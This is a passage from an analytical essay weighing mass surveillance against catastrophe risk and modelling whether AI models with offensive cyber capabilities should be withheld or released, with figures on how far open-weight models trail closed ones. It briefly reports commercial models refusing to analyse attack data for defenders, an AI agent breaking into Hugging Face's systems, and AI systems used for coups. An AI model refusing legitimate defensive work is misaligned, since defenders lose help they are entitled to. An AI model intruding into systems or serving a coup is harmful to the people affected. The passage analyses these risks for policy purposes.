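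Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse orders. AI could weaken this check too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the group, perhaps secretly. The Panopticon would be an obvious target for such a group, because software would already be doing most of the watching.

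A world government would be a single point of failure, since its collapse into tyranny would affect everybody. Suppose that any government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny in a given century. With one world government, there is a 10% chance that everybody lives under tyranny. With ten equally large governments that fail independently, the average share of humanity under tyranny is still 10%, but the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. It is therefore very likely that some free country survives, where people can flee and which others can copy. Real governments influence one another, so the true advantage is smaller.

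The best reply uses the same calculation. If each of the ten governments has a 10% chance of failing to police a black ball, and one failure is enough for disaster, the chance that at least one fails is 65%, compared with 10% for a single world government. Tyranny is total only if every government becomes tyrannical, while a Type-1 attack succeeds if any government fails to stop it. Dividing power therefore reduces the risk of total tyranny but increases the risk of a successful attack, so no number of governments minimizes both.

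Better design might soften this trade-off. Nielsen suggests looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves ordinary liberties intact. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet technology companies seem to have done individuals surprisingly little harm. He also finds it encouraging that nobody has tried very hard to improve on past surveillance agencies, which mostly had little outside oversight, rarely divided their work among people with different motives and often faced no competition.

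But Apple can't imprison anyone, as Nielsen more or less acknowledges, and its customers can buy a different phone. He also says that surveillance tends towards monopoly much more naturally than computing does, so it is unclear where the competition would come from. Nobody has carried out the research programme he proposes, so it is not yet a strong answer to the lock-in argument.

### Fear of catastrophe as a route to tyranny

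In four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, argued in biblical terms that fear of Armageddon would bring the Antichrist to power. In his account, a would-be world ruler would talk constantly about nuclear war, climate change and AI, promise peace and safety, and end up ruling a single world state that stifles science.

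Caplan had described a secular version on Econlib seventeen years earlier (2008). In a scenario he considered particularly scary, "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government", which then turns totalitarian. He argued that the history of totalitarianism shows moderation and inaction are underrated. Countries that did nothing in particular about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, he wrote, while those that waged total war on it often starved.

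This is plausible as a prediction about politics, and Bostrom similarly expects the public to support mass imprisonment after the loss of a few cities. But a fear that is useful to tyrants can still be justified. The argument depends on the fear being "overblown", and neither Thiel's theology nor Caplan's history settles whether that is true for a given technology. The argument also gives anyone who wants to avoid a panicked turn to tyranny a reason to prevent the disaster that would set off the panic.

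Most measures against catastrophe don't need a world government. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that asteroid watchers were asking for a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers. Caplan said he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

### Whether oppression creates attackers

Bostrom says little about where the apocalyptic residual comes from. Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with him, thinks totalitarianism produces a significant part of it. His example is Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Years later, she picks up a message from an alien civilization and invites it to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance grows into oppression, oppression radicalizes more people, and the new attackers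 make the world more vulnerable.

A novel isn't evidence of how common such people are. Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire radicalized by environmentalist ideology, so even in the novel some attackers come from a free country. Ćirković cites many scholars on the nihilism of totalitarian movements but offers no data on how many people repression turns into would-be mass murderers.

If *N* people each attempt an attack and the police stop each one with probability *q*, the expected number of successful attacks is *N*(1 − *q*). If police stop 90% of attacks but their methods multiply the number of attackers by ten, as many attacks succeed as would with no police. If they stop 99%, the number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. The near-perfect system that Bostrom has in mind might stop 99.999%, in which case the number would have to grow 100,000-fold,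 from 8,000 people to 800 million.

So the vicious circle is mainly a problem for leaky systems. But any near-perfect system would be leaky while the authorities were building it, and it might already be oppressive enough to create enemies.

The arithmetic also assumes that the police are equally good at catching everyone, but they are worse at catching people who work inside the system. Ye sends her message from a secret military base where the state has put her to work. Catherine Brewer, in *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, expects that if surveillance closed off other ways of doing harm, malicious people would try to get jobs running the surveillance.

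Ćirković would rather shrink the residual through deradicalization, and he hopes that people who turned against a totalitarian state have a moral core that makes them easier to win back. He also wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies so that they can identify the black balls in advance and avoid developing them. But such a map would also help attackers. Nielsen notes that naming a dangerous possibility can be almost enough to bring it about, and that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several founders of the leading AI companies.

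### Few attackers and better defences

Another objection is that the danger is too small to justify the Panopticon. Brewer argues that few people want a global catastrophe. Some might threaten one to achieve a political goal, but governments can negotiate with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake, such as members of doomsday cults, are fewer and probably less competent, and they are dangerous only if they also have the knowledge and the means. She adds that it already seems possible to do terrible harm, and some people want to, yet it keeps not happening. Perhaps it is harder than it looks, the people who want to do it are less capable than we imagine, or existing prevention works better than we think.

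All three explanations are reasonable, but a small number of potential attackers is less reassuring than it seems. If the number of attackers needed is as uncertain as Bostrom thinks, cutting the residual from 8,000 people to eight capable ones would still leave about 23% of the risk, because some black balls would need only a handful of attackers. Nielsen also urges caution about taking comfort from a quiet past, because someone who understands a system can directly target weak points that random events would take a very long time to hit.

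Tabarrok assumes that every black ball has a technological "antidote" somewhere in the urn. Cheap vaccines, better masks or a stronger immune system could each protect against engineered pathogens, as Bostrom wants surveillance to do. Tabarrok concludes that faster and broader progress is safer because society would more often find the antidote in time. He says that drawing several balls at once helps, since a black ball and its antidote might come out together.

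He is right about the direction of this last effect, but the effect is tiny unless people draw a large part of the urn at once. If an urn of 1,000 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, someone drawing one ball at a time will get the antidote first half the time. Drawing two at a time raises the chance of safety from 50% to 50.05%, and drawing a hundred at a time raises it to about 55%. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, the chance of drawing every antidote before its black ball is one in 1,024 when balls are drawn singly. So if drawing even one black ball before its antidote is fatal, having an antidote for every danger guarantees very little.

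Faster research helps more if there is some time between a discovery and its misuse, because it then shortens the dangerous period. But a commenter on Tabarrok's essay objected that a defence must be deployed as well as discovered. Some defences have to work everywhere all the time to stop an attack that may need to succeed only once, in one place. Tabarrok replied that the outcome depends on cost. If a virus costs an attacker $5 per infection, for example, a vaccine at $1 per dose might be cheap enough to count as an antidote. Antidotes do work by that definition, but a given danger may not have one. Research can also speed up without factories and vaccination campaigns keeping pace.

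Tabarrok estimates that humanity has made more than 500 million inventions and discoveries without drawing a black ball, and concludes that black balls must be very rare. Yet he also calculates that if invention keeps accelerating, people might make 3 billion inventions a year by 2200. Even if each batch of 100,000 were 99.993% safe, the chance of getting through such a year unharmed would be only about 12%. Progress that fast would be very dangerous unless the antidotes kept up, and his only evidence that they would is a general confidence in technology.

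### When surveillance would pay

These arguments leave two risks to compare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Panopticon would cut the chance of a catastrophe this century from 10% to 4% but add a 5% chance of permanent lock-in. It would then lower the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points and raise the risk of lock-in by 5, so whether it is worthwhile would depend on how bad each outcome is.

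If extinction counts as a loss of 1, the loss from permanent lock-in is 1 minus the value of the locked-in future as a fraction of the value of a free one. If life under the regime were half as good as life in freedom, lock-in would be half as bad as extinction. Lock-in is worse than extinction only if the regime's subjects would, on the whole, be better off never having lived. Caplan, with Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in mind, raises that possibility, writing that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts both extinction and an enforced dystopia with no way out as existential catastrophes, though belonging to the same category doesn't make them equally bad.

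The Panopticon's net benefit also depends on how many catastrophes would be permanent. Civilization might recover from one that only just met Bostrom's threshold. The table shows the net benefit in percentage points of extinction risk, first if every catastrophe causes extinction and then if only one in ten does. It excludes harm from catastrophes that humanity recovers from.

| How bad lock-in is | Every catastrophe is extinction | One catastrophe in ten is extinction |
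|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as extinction | +3.5 | −1.9 |
| As bad as extinction | +1.0 | −4.4 |
| Twice as bad as extinction | −4.0 | −9.4 |

With these numbers, the Panopticon is worthwhile only if catastrophes are usually permanent and lock-in is less than 1.2 times as bad as extinction. Caplan's estimates are far less favourable to it. If unifying the world raised the risk of totalitarianism from 0.1% to 25%, then even eliminating the entire 10% risk of extinction would be worthwhile only if lock-in were less than 40% as bad as extinction. However, Caplan counts totalitarianism as lock-in if it lasts just 1,000 years, which would be a small part of a future lasting millions.

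Defenders of surveillance can also reply that a catastrophe may lead to tyranny. If nine catastrophes in ten were survivable and half of those ended in permanent dictatorship, preventing catastrophes would avoid 2.7 points of lock-in risk, and the Panopticon would add only 2.3 points overall instead of 5. If lock-in is as bad as extinction and one catastrophe in ten is final, the net result improves from −4.4 to −1.7, which is still a loss.

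The risk also depends on how long the system lasts. A 0.1% yearly chance of lock-in adds up to about 5% over 50 years but 39% over 500. A temporary system could therefore be worthwhile even if a permanent one isn't, provided that someone can switch it off, which Tabarrok doubts.

These arguments give great weight to the distant future, which governments may not be entitled to do. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think democratic governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they say already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

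That kind of analysis is hard on the Panopticon. Preventing a 6% chance that 15% of people die saves 0.9% of the population on average. Everybody, however, would have to wear the tag. If wearing it made life even 1% worse, the loss would exceed the lives saved, before counting any risk of lock-in. (If the catastrophe were extinction, the system would pay as long as the tag made life less than 6% worse.)

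Narrower controls need to achieve much less. Suppose that inspecting a few kinds of facility cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 points, half as much as the Panopticon, but added only 0.1 point of lock-in risk. Such inspections would come out ahead in every cell of the table, and almost nobody would have to wear a monitoring device.

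## Mathematical models of releasing or restricting dangerous AI

Restricting an AI model delays people only until they find something else that does the same job. Some would find it quickly and others might never find it, so the value of a restriction depends on whom it delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A laboratory already has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it has four options:

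- Controlled access: people use the model only through the developer's service or with its approval.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the model now, and everyone gets the weights at a later date.
- Safeguarded open weights: the laboratory publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards that a skilled user can strip out.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the laboratory publishes them at once with almost no safeguards.

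Commey divides the users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or switch to a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic misusers can do none of this and act mainly when access is easy. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organizations, many of them short of money.

### How long restriction delays each group

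Commey assumes that a group's wait for an adequate substitute is exponentially distributed, so its chance of finding one in the next week doesn't depend on how long it has been looking. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year, it waits 1/*λ* years on average, and its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Immediate release gives everybody the capability at once, so the usefulness it adds for a group at time *t* is e^(−*λt*) multiplied by how useful the capability is to that group.

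His illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries (spies and organized criminals) and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. At one year, release helps defenders more than these adversaries, adding 0.50 of the full capability for defenders and e^(−0.95), or about 0.39, for the adversaries. Opportunists, who misuse AI casually, would hardly ever find a substitute, so they gain the most, nearly the full capability.

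This comparison assumes that the capability is equally useful to everyone. In Commey's baseline, it is worth 1.10 to an adversary and 0.95 to a defender, which narrows the gap at one year, with adversaries gaining 0.43 and defenders 0.47. Over any period shorter than about seven months, adversaries gain more. The order also reverses if defenders are quicker. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders.

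Commey also adds up each group's access over the whole future, discounted at 35% a year, so that half the weight falls in the first two years. Under restriction, adversaries have a substitute during 73% of this discounted future and defenders during 67%. Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders. This advantage alone doesn't justify release, because the comparison leaves out the opportunists and irreversible losses.

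### Why a capability gap is not a waiting time

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. These lags may not be reliable estimates of how long an actor would wait for a capability without release. If they are used as mean waiting times, four months corresponds to a rate of 3 a year, and release would add only 5% of the capability at one year. With a mean wait of seven months, release would add 18%. If adversaries needed four months and defenders seven, defenders would gain 3.6 times as much from release as adversaries, and withholding the model would do little to stop serious attackers.

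A capability gap is the time between two release dates, but how long a group waits for a capability depends on the group and its task. An intelligence agency that steals a model's weights doesn't have to wait for a comparable open release. A small hospital may still be waiting long after that release, because open-weight models can require a lot of hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3. The wait may also differ by task, since a model that matches another at finding software flaws may be no substitute for it at breaking into a network unaided.

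An open release also ends the wait for many people on the same day. Commey treats the groups' waits as independent and acknowledges that his model rules out such common shocks, which matter most for opportunists. In his baseline, controlled access permanently prevents 96% of the opportunistic misuse that minimally restricted weights would allow. If opportunists could download and run an equally good model after six months, withholding the first one would prevent misuse only until then, and those six months account for only 16% of the discounted total. A short gap between the two models therefore weakens the case for withholding the first, even against people with no other way to get the capability.

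### When release overtakes control

In a simplified version of the model, where harm is proportional to capability, restriction avoids a share *ρ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with immediate access, where *ρ* is the discount rate and *λ* is the rate at which these adversaries gain access despite restriction. At the baseline, this share is 27%. Release is better if the protection defenders add plus the general benefits of openness, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses, outweighs the harm that restriction avoids.

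If those other effects are worth 20% of the adversaries' harm, release becomes better than control when adversaries find substitutes at a rate above 1.4 a year, which is an average wait of less than 8.6 months. If they are worth only 10%, the average wait must be less than 3.8 months. If they are negative, control is better even when every sophisticated adversary already has an equivalent model. The threshold rate falls as distributed defenders become more productive, provided that release reaches enough additional defenders.

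A laboratory can abuse this result by pointing out that its competitors will publish anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think that researchers should set that consideration aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. In Commey's model, the rates of separate routes to a substitute add up. If half of the adversaries' rate of 0.95 came from other laboratories' open releases, a joint restriction would cut the rate to 0.475 and raise the capability kept from adversaries at one year from 0.39 to 0.62. Each laboratory could therefore be right that holding back alone achieves little, even though a joint restriction would achieve a good deal more.

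### A head start for defenders

A defender-first window gives a real head start only if the selected defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of this is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

In the baseline, defenders take 4.8 months on average to deploy, and a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. A longer window hardly helps, since even an endless one would succeed only 72% of the time. If adversaries needed just four months on average, an endless window would succeed 45% of the time. Commey also gives a bleaker example in which defenders take two years and adversaries three months. One-year and endless windows would then both succeed about 11% of the time.

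In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable result. They model an attacker and a defender competing over a few software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or reverse-engineer the patch. A laboratory decides how long to give defenders exclusive access to its newest model.

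When attackers and defenders always had the same model, upgrading both from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders about as well off as before. Giving defenders Mythos Preview first lowered the frequency back to 0.27, and the best head start was 24 weeks. Across four such transitions between models, giving defenders some head start was the best choice in 80 to 95% of random draws. The draws varied how well each model performs each step, but GPT-5.1 produced the underlying estimates by playing five security experts. The percentages therefore measure how much those simulated experts disagreed, not how often the policy would work.

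Landolt and colleagues also assume the attacker has only the previous model until the window closes. Adding Commey's waiting times makes a large difference. At his baseline rate, an adversary has a 65% chance of still lacking a substitute after 24 weeks. If the average wait is four months, the chance is 25%.

### What decides the ranking

Commey's full model also lets a large advantage for attackers do disproportionately more harm than a small one. The table shows his baseline results. The second column shows net welfare, so higher is better. The third shows his formula applied only to the harms, without the benefits of access or the cost of delay, so lower is better.

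| Policy | Net welfare | Harm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window (1.72 years) | −1.07 | 1.65 |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.11 | 2.08 |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 1.69 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.96 | 3.10 |

In this baseline, publishing safeguarded weights immediately is more harmful than controlled access. It ranks higher only because Commey assumes much larger benefits from it (0.34 a year against 0.08), including privacy, competition, local control and the ability to audit the model. Those benefits may well be real, but the higher ranking does not mean that release is safer.

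Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights were the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

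The amount of opportunistic misuse affected controlled access the most. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its win rate fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness grew. The speed of sophisticated adversaries mattered less, although arguments about withholding focus mostly on it. Controlled access won 25.3% of the time against the slowest adversaries and 12.9% against the fastest. Safeguarded open weights won more often when many independent defenders were productive, with their win rate rising from 26.8% to 60.4%.

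Surveillance can do harm in the model in two ways. It can lower the yearly benefit of controlled access, or it can cause a one-time loss, for example if someone captures the system politically. This loss is zero in the baseline, and varying it from zero to 0.65 roughly halved the share of cases in which controlled access won. Commey considers a developer that sees what its users type, which is far milder than Bostrom's Panopticon, but the risk of lock-in would also count toward the one-time loss. If premise 3 is true, that loss would be very large.

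The loss from a catastrophe is also an input. Commey assigns safeguarded open release a one-time loss of 0.38 because nobody can recall the weights. If that loss were above about 0.73, controlled access would beat immediate release, and above about 1.2 it would also beat any defender-first window of up to two years. The model gives no basis for choosing among these values. It also discounts harm ten years away to 3% of its full weight, so the weight given to extinction or permanent tyranny depends entirely on the one-time losses the analyst chooses.

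What a model like this can do is identify the quantity that an argument depends on. Someone who says that criminals will get the technology anyway is making a claim about *λ*, and it may be true of organized crime and false of a bored teenager. Someone who says that openness lets thousands of people fix flaws is making a claim about defensive productivity. The model cannot supply either value. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured:

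- how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute
- how long defenders need, and what it costs them
- how quickly defenders turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only easy public access would create, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defence comes from broad participation
- how often a closed model's safeguards obstruct legitimate defensive work

Restrictions on AI models can cause practical problems for defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attack data because it contained real exploits, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines.

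### Whether more capability on both sides helps defenders

Landolt and colleagues find that better AI for everyone leaves defenders no better off. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) had argued that the effect depends on how much both sides already invest, with more effort on both sides helping the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds 10, the attacker expects to have 9 usable flaws. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100.

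Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion shows the same pattern, with small armies leaving gaps in a front and large ones filling it. They list several conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern, though it can also arise without them. These include that a defender can fully protect any single point and can eventually protect every point. Missile defence probably never reaches full protection, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. If one interceptor meets each missile and stops it 90% of the time, 10 missiles produce one hit on average and 1,000 produce 100.

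The two models of software differ mainly in what happens after a defender finds a flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume the flaw is fixed immediately. Landolt and colleagues assume users must first install a patch, at a rate based on an industry average of about 63 days, and that better AI does not speed this up. Both assumptions are plausible. AI that finds nearly every flaw before a program ships would avoid the delay, but programs already in use would remain exposed.

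Neither pattern is very reassuring when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. Even if each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to find about one that the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear, and they leave attacks with pathogens for later work.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that lessons from software apply to AI in general. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because they can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone. But when criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which nobody can patch. At the other extreme from software flaws, publishing a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter. They tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction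 of AI cases. They were writing when the main worry was machine-written text. Their argument is weaker for AI that finds software flaws, because that is the field where they thought disclosure worked best.

### Which attackers gain the most

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what a laboratory publishes. A scientific insight helps experts who came close to finding it, while trained model weights help people who could not have paid for the training.

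Whether those people could then cause a catastrophe depends partly on how many obstacles remain. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. Weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones but are less likely to succeed at any given step. In this model, a successful attack would probably come from a powerful actor, because weak actors' lower chances at each step multiply along the chain. With fewer steps, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

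The change can be sharp. In an invented example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing a step, and ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks.

| Steps in the chain | Weak actors | Powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

If AI removed two of the five steps, the powerful actors would succeed about a quarter more often and the weak ones a hundred times more often. Bostrom's easy nukes are the extreme case, with hardly any steps left. But Sandberg and Nelson also find that the hardest step is the main limit on success. If AI made four of the five steps trivial and left the weak actors a one in 100,000 chance at the fifth, their expected number of successes would still be only 0.1.

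Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has such a step, because a designer can't tell how a new organism will spread without extensive and expensive testing. He concludes that only well-funded groups that intend harm could build a catastrophic agent, and that governments should use intelligence agencies to look for these groups' large research programmes instead of restricting access for everyone. If he is right, premise 2 fails for engineered pandemics, since looking for a few large programmes doesn't require watching everybody. His conclusion depends on that step staying hard for people with few resources, even when they have help from AI.

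## Measurements of how quickly AI capabilities spread

How long a restricted AI model's capabilities stay unavailable to most people depends largely on how soon someone publishes an equally capable model. To measure this delay, researchers test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the time between the two releases. Most results since late 2025 fall between two and eight months.

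### British tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight normally need a professional with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

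AISI also built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Fully breaching it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. Each model had ten tries. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range.

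AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, and a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates their capabilities slightly. It warns against applying the results to other fields, such as biology.

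The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI could not tell whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly, but Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, largely did. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits on its own.

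Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the research organization Epoch AI came to a similar conclusion. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October. That is between the scores of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and those of GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. By October the best closed models had reached 171.

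### Broader measures

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a general index. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months. This is weak evidence that the gap had grown, because the new figure is well inside the earlier interval and the method had changed.

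For the 2026 estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of these samples, which is a generous rule. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score would raise the average gap to six months.

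*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days older. By December 3, no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

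A lag measured on release day is always a low point, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. If a new one came out every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would climb from 64 to 164 days between releases and average 114 days. That is close to Epoch's four months, so the two sets of results differ less than they seem to.

Forecasts of when the gap will close have a poor record. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that the gap would close on that date, but Raschka found a lag of 93 days that day. Data in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, could be used to make a similar forecast. Based on the length of tasks that models can complete, the report estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models handle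 tasks 1.74 times as long. Task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

The gap could also widen. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which companies that release their weights get less of.

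### Why the figures differ

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the method used. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, level with the best closed model of the time, while Raschka puts it 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* compares models on benchmarks suited to their era and finds that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 that December.

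The choice of test matters at least as much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models much as AISI does. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, although the same model was only five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores on several kinds of test, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
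|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Building browser exploits (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

Almost no gap is visible on the mathematics and science tests, because every model gets nearly everything right. The gap is large on the hardest tests, and it is larger on CAISI's private software test than on the public one. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. On its private test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was released in February. It judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, which was six months old.

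Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind when the questions were private and 4 to 6 months behind when they were public. Developers can train a model on public questions or similar ones, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Part of the difference may also come from the testing, because people who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes work slightly worse than the originals.

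Scores also depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10%. CAISI measured the closed models' full ability by switching off their outer safeguards, which the public can't do. An attacker whom every closed service refuses may therefore first get a capability from an open-weight model, even if the measured gap between open and closed models is short.

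All these figures measure past gaps. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 in December, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 368. Nobody knows yet how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368. Closed developers may also have had models that strong for some time before releasing one, in which case the true gap is longer.

### The routes by which capabilities spread

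All the figures so far measure proliferation through publication, because testers can only compare models that someone has released. Capabilities also spread by other routes, for which there is less evidence.

A rival can develop the same capability independently, sometimes within weeks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month. Anthropic offered its model only to selected defenders, but OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale, so withholding Mythos Preview kept that level of capability off the market only briefly.

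Capabilities can also spread through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes a great many questions and replies, but no access to the stronger model's weights. Its contribution is hard to measure because testers can't easily tell from a finished model whose answers its developer used. In principle, a limited release should slow distillation. GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could use, but this doesn't show how much distillation matters, because GLM-5.3's developer could have used answers from GPT-5.5 instead.

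No published measurement would detect the theft of a leading model's weights. The lack of confirmed public cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a spy agency that had stolen the weights would be unlikely to announce it.

The fall in the computation needed to train capable models is easier to document. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-5, which was under six months older and scored only slightly higher, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Better training methods or distillation could each produce such a reduction. Chinese developers have not fallen far behind despite a shortage of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, yet the leading open-weight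 model is Chinese.

Running a model gets cheaper too. AISI compared what its tests would cost at the developers' advertised prices:

| | Full-length network attack | Short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

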